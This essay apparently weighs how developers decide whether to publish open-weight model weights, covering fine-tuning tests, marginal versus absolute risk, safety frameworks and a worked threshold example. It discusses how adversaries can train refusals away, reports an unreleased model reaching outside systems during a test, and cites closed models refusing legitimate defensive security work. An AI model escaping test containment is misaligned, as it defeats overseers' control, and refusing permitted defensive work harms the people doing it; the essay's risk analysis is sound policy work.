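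How gpt-oss compared with existing models depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through testing. It concluded that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not advance the frontier much. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, the case for releasing gpt-oss would have been weaker, even with the same scores.

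The answer about fine-tuning depended on the quality of the red team. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and a new test based on procedures that are not online.

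One urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not adopt was to run all its tests with a method that selects the best of several attempts. It had tried similar methods in some tests and expected little further gain. That may well be right, but an upper limit is only as reliable as the methods used to estimate it, so each omission is a reason to allow a larger margin of error.

Successive releases can lead to a dangerous model even if every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little risk. Suppose the threshold for serious danger is a score of 70 and the best open model scores 58. If each new release adds three points, the fourth reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already available.

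### Safety frameworks and official guidance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tests that approximate the full capability an adversary could get from a model. Testers should use a version that hardly ever refuses, give it the best available tools, and fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model also requires a new assessment if the old one no longer applies.

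OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may later do, since methods keep improving. Redwood Research wants the tests to provide an upper bound, but its warning about open-sourced models supports OpenAI's caution. A score below the threshold is therefore not enough to justify release unless the developer also allows for the improvement it expects.

The commitment to fine-tuning is fairly weak, since it appears only as a bracketed example of how to adapt tests to the access users will have. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models in general. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below High, the framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the new model unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

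The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High capability and weaker safeguards, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Refusals could hardly meet that last condition in an open-weight model, because users can train them away. Filtering the pretraining data might meet it, if the filter worked.

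In 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company still treats test results as a lower bound and now commits to appropriate safety margins. OpenAI says it has in some cases treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, OpenAI can act on a hosted model, but it may be unable to do much about a model whose weights are already public.

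The rules may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree that their testers will at least match the means of the people likely to misuse a model. The code lists fine-tuning as one technique for this. Signatories' safety margins must also allow for possible improvements in capability after the assessment.

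In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to gather evidence on the risks of open weights and did not recommend restricting them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in computer security. If that lag holds, an ability that only closed models have today could appear in a downloadable model by next summer.

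### What developers report about their own models

When Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests in computer security. The other open models in its comparison ranged from 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 94% for Kimi K3. As Wallace and colleagues point out, such figures describe only the model as released, before anyone has trained the refusals away. They are useful for judging the risk from a casual user who asks for something harmful, but of little use for estimating the worst case.

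Before publishing the weights, Mistral also gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation and expanded computer security abilities. Testers with this access can see what the model does when it refuses less often. Finding out what further training would add requires training the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling.

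Sometimes the most alarming assessment of a model comes from outside the company that developed it. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in a late September report that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to check its conclusions but not to dismiss them. The model had already been public for weeks when the report came out, so the report could help defenders prepare but could not affect the decision to release it.

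### One decision in numbers

Here is an invented example of how the choice of test can determine the outcome. A developer will not publish a model that could reach 70 on a test of hazardous skill. It uses this rule:

publish only if test score + margin < 70

The margin allows for improvement after release, and past experience suggests a margin of 8 points. The model scores 50 with ordinary prompting, 58 after training on easy questions in the same subject, and 63 after training on expert data.

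| Test the developer runs | Score | Score plus margin of 8 | Decision | Margin at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 50 | 58 | Publish | 20 |
| Easy training in the same subject | 58 | 66 | Publish | 12 |
| Training on expert data | 63 | 71 | Withhold | 7 |

The model is the same in every row. Without a margin, the developer would publish it whichever test it ran. With a margin of 8, the developer would withhold it only after taking on the work and expense of training on expert data. This creates a poor incentive, because a developer that runs weaker tests is more likely to be able to publish under its own rule.

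If the developer ran only the easy test and estimated the rest, it would make the wrong decision. Hase and colleagues found that easy training usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. At those rates, expert data would add between 8 and 11.4 points to the prompted score, for a result between 58 and 61.4. Even the higher figure plus the margin is 69.4, so the developer would publish. But easy training actually recovered only 8 of 13 points, or 62%, so the developer should have withheld the model under the rule.

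Easy material that is further from the target tends to recover less of the gain from expert data, which makes the estimate worse. If it recovered 40%, a gain of 8 points from easy training would imply a gain of 20 from expert data, and the model would reach 70 before the developer added any margin. Easy training can therefore reveal a risk, but a small gain from it is weak evidence that a model is safe from people with better data.

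The margin for later improvements in training methods needs as much care as the score. One way to estimate it is to train an older model on expert data twice, first with the methods available at its release and then with those available a year later. If the score rises from 55 to 63, the margin for a year is 8. Comparing the older model's prompted score with its later fine-tuned score would give a larger number, but that number would include the ordinary effect of fine-tuning. Adding it to a score that already reflects fine-tuning would count that effect twice.

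A release decision depends partly on how far ahead the developer looks. Suppose methods add 8 points in the first year, and each later year adds half as much as the year before. The total gain would approach 16 points, raising the model's score from 58 to nearly 74 even on the easy test. Over several years, though, other developers will probably publish stronger models, and this one will matter less. A developer could reasonably look ahead only until that happens, but it would then be relying on other developers' releases to justify its own.

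Chance also affects the expert-data score. If it could be off by four points in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 67 to 75, above or below the threshold of 70. The developer could also change the decision by lowering the margin from 8 to 6 or raising the threshold to 72, and could easily justify either change afterwards. It should therefore set the margin and the threshold before it sees the scores.

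A total of 71 also does not prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI says that some of its tests can help rule out a new level of capability, but that a high score does not establish that the model has reached that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. In this example, the developer has a good reason to ask for such a study before making a decision it cannot reverse.

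### Publishing when the added risk is low

Supporters of open release argue that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally good one. This argument is strong in late 2026. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable Chinese open-weight models. On an index of how well models find, reproduce and repair security flaws, Mistral Large 4 scored 51% and a recent version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57%. By that measure, the Mistral model added little to what an attacker could already get.

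The technology industry has made a broader case for openness. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated July 24, notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories and quotes the letter's warning that closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail without outsiders noticing. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter to oppose a possible ban. Nvidia makes chips that run AI models, so it has a commercial interest in their spread.

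The comparison with open-source software works better for accidents than for misuse. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, its maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. People who want to misuse a model have no reason to install a safer version.

OpenAI, which also signed the letter, argues that safety policy for the most advanced models should not become an indirect policy on open weights. It says most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. That is a fair objection to rules that treat every open model as dangerous. But if open models are only four to seven months behind in computer security, a model well short of the frontier can still match the abilities that earlier frontier models had when their developers decided they needed strict safeguards.

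The strongest objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases add up. Each developer compares its model with the last one, and nobody is responsible for the total. An absolute ceiling on risk would prevent this only if developers kept to it after a competitor had exceeded it.

Test scores also leave out some of the risk a release can add. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one can run on a system with 16 gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops have. A model that only matches the best existing one on a test may still add risk if far more people can run it.

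### Waiting until worst-case tests pass

A developer cannot undo publication, so it has good reason to wait for thorough tests when the possible harm is very large. Waiting also best fits the evidence on latent ability.

But such tests are expensive, and a university or small company could not easily repeat the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If every developer had to run them, only a few large companies might be able to release open models, which is close to what their supporters most want to avoid. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

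Delaying a release also harms people who defend computer systems. They often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can repair it, and closed models may refuse to help with this. On one test that requires a model to reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. Mistral adds that losing access to a model in the middle of an attack can be a serious security risk.

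Closed developers could reduce this drawback by giving verified defenders a version that does not refuse. OpenAI's framework allows trust-based access. But the developer would then decide who counts as a defender, and a hospital or a small foreign company might find it hard to qualify. Such organizations might also be unable to send sensitive data to someone else's servers. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it similarly noted that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles.

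Researchers need access to weights as well. Many of the experiments on easy training, locked abilities and reinforcement learning used Qwen or Llama models that anyone could download and retrain. Without such models, people outside a few companies would know far less about the risks of publishing them. But researchers can often use an older or smaller model to study how training works, so a delay of some months would harm them less than it would harm someone defending a network against attackers with the latest tools.

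Finally, a developer could wait forever for a conclusive pass, because if every test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, no test can prove that it will stay below the threshold. A policy of waiting therefore becomes a ban that nobody has openly defended, unless it specifies a budget, an adversary and a margin.

### Filtering knowledge and releasing in stages

A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by removing hazardous material from the data before pretraining, so that later training has less to bring out. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, this filtering held up well against fine-tuning, though only in small models and on tests of factual knowledge. It would let a developer publish a model that is useful for most purposes without relying on refusals to prevent misuse.

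The strongest objection to filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is that the same knowledge helps people who treat and prevent disease. A filter strict enough to work will probably remove some of it, and they would have to add it back. Filtering also comes too late for an already trained model. It seems less promising in computer security, where an attacker's skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

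A determined adversary might also restore the missing knowledge through further pretraining. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary might gain little from a quick round of extra biology text, because halving some of the biology text had made little difference to gpt-oss. That may not hold for a large model whose training data was filtered much more strictly.

Releasing a model in stages gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still change its plans. Mistral left about three weeks between its preview and the release of the weights, and Thinking Machines Lab planned about a week for Inkling 2 Small. Even a short period can help in computer security, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have unrestricted access to it. In biology, there are usually no comparable flaws that defenders could fix within weeks.

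People using a hosted preview mostly send the model requests, while the main danger of open weights comes from retraining. A preview that reveals no problems is therefore weak evidence that a release will be safe. The developer can learn more from the preview by letting trusted outsiders fine-tune the model on its own servers, with specialist data and enough time to improve their methods. These outsiders should also test the version that the public will receive. If the developer keeps training the model during the preview, as Mistral did, earlier results may not apply to the released version.
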